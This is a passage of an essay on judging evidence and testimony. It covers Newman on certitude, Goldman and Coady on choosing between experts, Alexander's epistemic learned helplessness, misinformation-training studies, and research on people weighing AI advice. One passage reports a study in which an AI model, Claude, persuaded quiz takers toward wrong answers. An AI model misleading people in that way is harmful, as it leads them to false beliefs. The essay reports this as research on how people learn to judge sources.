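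The illative sense has a difficult job, because a small doubt about independence can undo a great deal of convergence. Suppose that twenty people would each confirm a true story 60% of the time and a false one 30% of the time. If all twenty independently confirm the story, the ratio is 2²⁰, or about a million. Now suppose there is one chance in a hundred that they are all repeating what one of them said. The ratio falls to about 2. Twenty independent witnesses of this quality would all confirm even a true story only about once in 27,000 times, so when they do all agree, they almost certainly share a source. (With three witnesses, the same suspicion only lowers the ratio from 8 to about 7.4.)

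### Certainty about false claims

The obvious objection to Newman is that people often feel certain of things that are false. They change religions, back hopeless schemes and trust friends who betray them, and they may feel as sure of the new opinion as of the old. Newman himself states this objection at length and gives several answers.

He first says that a mistaken certitude shows a fault in the reasoning that led to it, not in the act of assenting to a conclusion. He imagines walking in moonlight and seeing a figure among the trees. As he comes closer, he becomes certain it is a man. Then he puts out his arm and finds only a shadow. He asks whether he should refuse to be certain about the shadow because he was wrong about the man. Surely he shouldn't, since the evidence is better the second time. But he felt certain both times, so he couldn't have used that feeling to decide which conclusion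 to trust.

He compares the sense of certitude to a clock's bell. If the bell strikes at the wrong time, the clock needs regulating, but nobody concludes that bells are useless. In his example, the clock's hands and bells all disagree while a sundial shows that it is two o'clock. The sundial matters more than he acknowledges, because without it nobody could regulate the clock. The sense of certitude needs a similar outside check, much as the students who took advice from an AI model learned whom to trust only when somebody marked the answers.

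Newman's third answer is that a person should allow for her past mistakes before she reaches a new conclusion, and need not consider them again afterwards. This is good advice, but it doesn't support his conclusion. Suppose she has felt certain of 1,000 claims and 50 have turned out to be false. If she knows nothing that distinguishes the next claim from those, she should think it 95% likely to be true. That is enough for most purposes, but she should still listen to anyone who says she is wrong.

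Newman thinks certitude is appropriate for elementary facts about the world and people's own lives, but he leaves public affairs, business and even the experimental sciences largely to opinion. He and Locke would therefore give much the same advice about whether a new drug works. They differ more over religion, where Newman argues that devotion and self-sacrifice need something firmer than a balance of arguments. Even if he is right, a believer's need for certitude doesn't show that her evidence supports it.

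Gage and Aquino (2023), in *Newman the Fallibilist*, argue that Newman was a fallibilist about knowledge, which means roughly that he thought a person can know something on evidence that doesn't rule out error. This makes his position more plausible, but it does not provide an independent way to check someone's judgment. Newman admits that the illative sense provides "no common measure between mind and mind". He describes learned historians who knew the same sources on early Greece and Rome and contradicted one another. One of them, George Grote, complained that scholars held opposite views of the Homeric poems with "equal and absolute persuasion". At most one side could be right, and a lay reader could not tell which from how sure the scholars were.

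### Choosing between experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that might help a layperson choose between two experts who disagree: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other assessments of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Laypeople have trouble judging experts' arguments because only experts can check many of the premises. Goldman thinks a layperson can still learn something indirectly from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, that is some sign that the first knows more. He warns that speed and polish are weaker signs, since lawyers coach expert witnesses to have both.

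Counting experts has the same problem as counting people who say the bridge is closed. If an expert X accepts a claim and a second expert, Y, agrees, the combined likelihood ratio is

L(X and Y) = L(X) × P(Y agrees with X if the claim is true) / P(Y agrees with X if the claim is false)

If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, he will agree with X whether the claim is true or false, so his agreement adds no evidence. Goldman points out that this can happen even if Y doesn't always follow X. If Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, his agreement still adds nothing. Now suppose Y examines X's reasons and agrees 90% of the time when the claim is true but only 60% when it is false. His agreement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5 (90/60), even though he got the idea from X.

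A majority of experts can therefore be weaker evidence than a minority. If ten experts all took their view from one teacher, and each has a likelihood ratio of 2, together they still count for only 2. Three independent experts of the same quality on the other side count for 8, so the evidence favors the smaller group's view by 4 to 1. Goldman says he would not tell a novice to side with creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists, because he thinks creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions.

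Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but denies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions holds in general. The principle could mislead, for example, when disciples have chosen their teacher well. If a surgeon's colleagues all follow her lead because they have watched her operate for years, their agreement is evidence that she is good. A patient who doesn't know her record should trust her more because of it, though it adds much less once he knows her record.

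Interests are easier for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues compared economic analyses of new cancer drugs by who had funded them. Of the analyses funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of the drugs in each group deserved an unfavourable conclusion and that no study was unfair to a good drug. The nonprofit studies would then have avoided an unfavourable conclusion for all of the good drugs and 24% of the bad ones, a ratio of about 4. The company studies would have avoided one for all of the good drugs and 90% of the bad ones, a ratio of about 1.1. A reader should then learn almost nothing from a company's favourable report, but an unfavourable one would be strong evidence. (Companies may also have paid for studies of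 better drugs, in which case the gap exaggerates their bias.)

Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence of which experts to trust. A layperson can check some of an expert's past answers even if she can't judge the present one, because some claims that only experts can assess at first become easy for anyone to check later. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Likewise, a car owner who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked. If experts with good track records train or vouch for others, a layperson has some reason to trust those others too.

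But a juror cannot look up how often two expert witnesses have been right, and Goldman admits that laypeople will only occasionally know the relevant records. He calls his conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". A more recent paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, questions his approach but agrees that settling the disputed issue for oneself is an extremely unpromising alternative. People who start with a false belief may also use it to decide which experts have a good record. Someone who is sure that vaccines cause autism will think that the doctors who say so have been right all along.

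### When to ignore a convincing argument

Alexander had more hope for argument than for rhetoric in the essay on asymmetric weapons, but he is much more cautious about argument in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, which he published in 2013 and reposted in 2019. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, whose books rewrote ancient history, and found him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so obviously right that he was ashamed of having believed Velikovsky. The replies to those rebuttals convinced him that Velikovsky was right after all, and he went back and forth several more times.

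He escaped by reading other eccentric historians. They traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost civilisation of the Ice Age, or giant waves from a meteor. Their theories were incompatible, yet each seemed practically proven. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad in this field, so finding an argument convincing gave him no evidence that its conclusion was true (a likelihood ratio of 1, in the terms used here). He decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe and ignore any clever argument against it.

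His experience also shows a weakness in Goldman's advice about debates. A reader who stopped after any of the rounds would have thought the last writer had answered every objection. Answering objections is a useful sign of expertise only if both sides have had a full chance to respond and the reader can tell a real answer from something that sounds like one.

Alexander calls his policy "the correct Bayesian action", and it is correct if the ratio is 1. But he goes too far when he says he would not admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right. If he gave a theory a 2% chance of being true before he heard the argument, he should still give it 2% afterwards. A 2% chance might be too low to change his mind about the Bronze Age, but it might be high enough to justify a cheap test if the theory were that his water contained poison.

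The policy's obvious drawback is that it blocks correct arguments as well as false ones. Alexander says that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" is the claim that sounds weird, so a person there who rejected weird claims would keep believing in astrology. He also concedes that, although people who still take arguments seriously are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, only they can discover that something everybody believes is wrong.

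How much people lose by ignoring an argument depends on the subject. The printed argument for the puzzle about Linda had a ratio of about 11, because readers could check its two steps. Someone at even odds who accepted it would reach 92%, while someone who ignored it on principle would stay at 50%. But when people disagreed with an AI model whose record gave no clue to whether it was right, its success in persuading them had a ratio of only about 1.1, so they would have lost very little by ignoring it. Alexander says that he still trusts his own reason in most cases, and ignores arguments mainly in fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for misleading arguments. His claim that taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99% of people, 99% of the time, is a guess.

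Ignoring arguments protects people from bad ones by leaving them with the beliefs they already had, but it doesn't make them better at telling true claims from false ones. Alexander did better because he deferred to archaeologists, which required him to decide which experts to trust.

### Training people to doubt, or to tell the difference

Many programmes try to teach people to recognise false claims. Their designers often consider them successful if people believe fewer false headlines afterwards, but people who had merely become more suspicious of all headlines would also believe fewer false ones.

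Suppose a reader believes 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones. After a course, she believes 55% of the true ones and 18% of the false ones. In the bell-curve model described earlier, her ability to tell true headlines from false ones is the same as before, and she has only raised her threshold for believing a headline. If 950 of every 1,000 headlines she sees are true, she now believes 6 fewer false headlines and about 140 fewer true ones.

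This may have happened with some well-known inoculation games, which show people weak examples of manipulative techniques so that they can resist them later. In *Bad News*, the player pretends to be a producer of fake news and wins followers by using such techniques. *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, using a method that separates discrimination from response bias. Where the true and false headlines were comparable, players got no better at telling them apart and just called more of both false.

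Researchers who work on inoculation have answered this in two ways. Leder and colleagues (2024) added an exercise to the game in which players judged examples and learned whether they were right, and found that this did improve discrimination. Simchon and colleagues later pooled 33 inoculation experiments with about 37,000 participants, again separating discrimination from bias, and found that inoculation improved discrimination without making people more suspicious in general. One member of that team, Sander van der Linden, helped to create *Bad News*, but this isn't a reason to dismiss the result, because others can check it. However, the average across many programmes can be good even if particular games mostly teach suspicion. The study by Leder and colleagues has the clearer practical lesson, since it fits the other evidence that people learn whom and what to trust when they find out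 whether their judgments were right.

Interventions other than games can also make people doubt true claims. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes et al., 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones. This is a bad trade-off for people who mostly see accurate news, but it may be worthwhile for those who see a lot of propaganda.

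Another approach is to get more evidence. Wineburg and McGrew (2019), in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the site and were often taken in by official-looking logos and names. The fact-checkers quickly left the site and opened new tabs to see what others said about the organisation behind it. They reached better conclusions in much less time.

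In one task, participants compared the websites of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that had split from it over adoption by same-sex couples. All of the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, but only half of the historians and a fifth of the students did. Most of the students distrusted the better source, so they weren't too trusting in general. They needed information that they were unlikely to find on either website.

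Wineburg and colleagues later tested six lessons on this method in American high schools, and students who took them improved more than students in ordinary classes. Leaving the page should improve discrimination for the same reason a second independent witness does. A website's design, "About" page and list of experts all come from one source, however many reassuring details they contain.

Checking other sources fails when they are no better than the first. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett and colleagues (2024) asked people to search the internet to help them judge recent news stories. Searching made them more likely to believe the false ones, especially when the search engine returned low-quality sites. A false story may spread to many websites before anyone has checked it, so a reader who finds it on five of them may mistake one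 source for five independent ones.

Advice from AI systems raises the same question of whether people learn to discriminate or only to doubt. Feedback seems to teach them to discriminate between advisors. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, only the students given the answers as feedback came to follow the reliable model far more often than the unreliable one. Averaged over the two models, students followed the advice about equally often with feedback (44%) and without it (43%), so feedback had not made them more suspicious of AI in general.

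The quiz takers in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* also learned to resist Claude as the quiz went on, mainly when it argued for wrong answers. Together these results suggest a simple way to test a chatbot, by asking it several questions whose answers one already knows, on the subject where one wants help. The test can expose an unreliable chatbot, but it can't rule out one that is right about easy questions and wrong about hard ones.

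When a user checks one chatbot's answer with another, agreement adds evidence only to the extent that the second would have answered differently if the first were wrong. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so both answers may share the same mistake. She would usually learn more by finding and reading the trial or document that they rely on.
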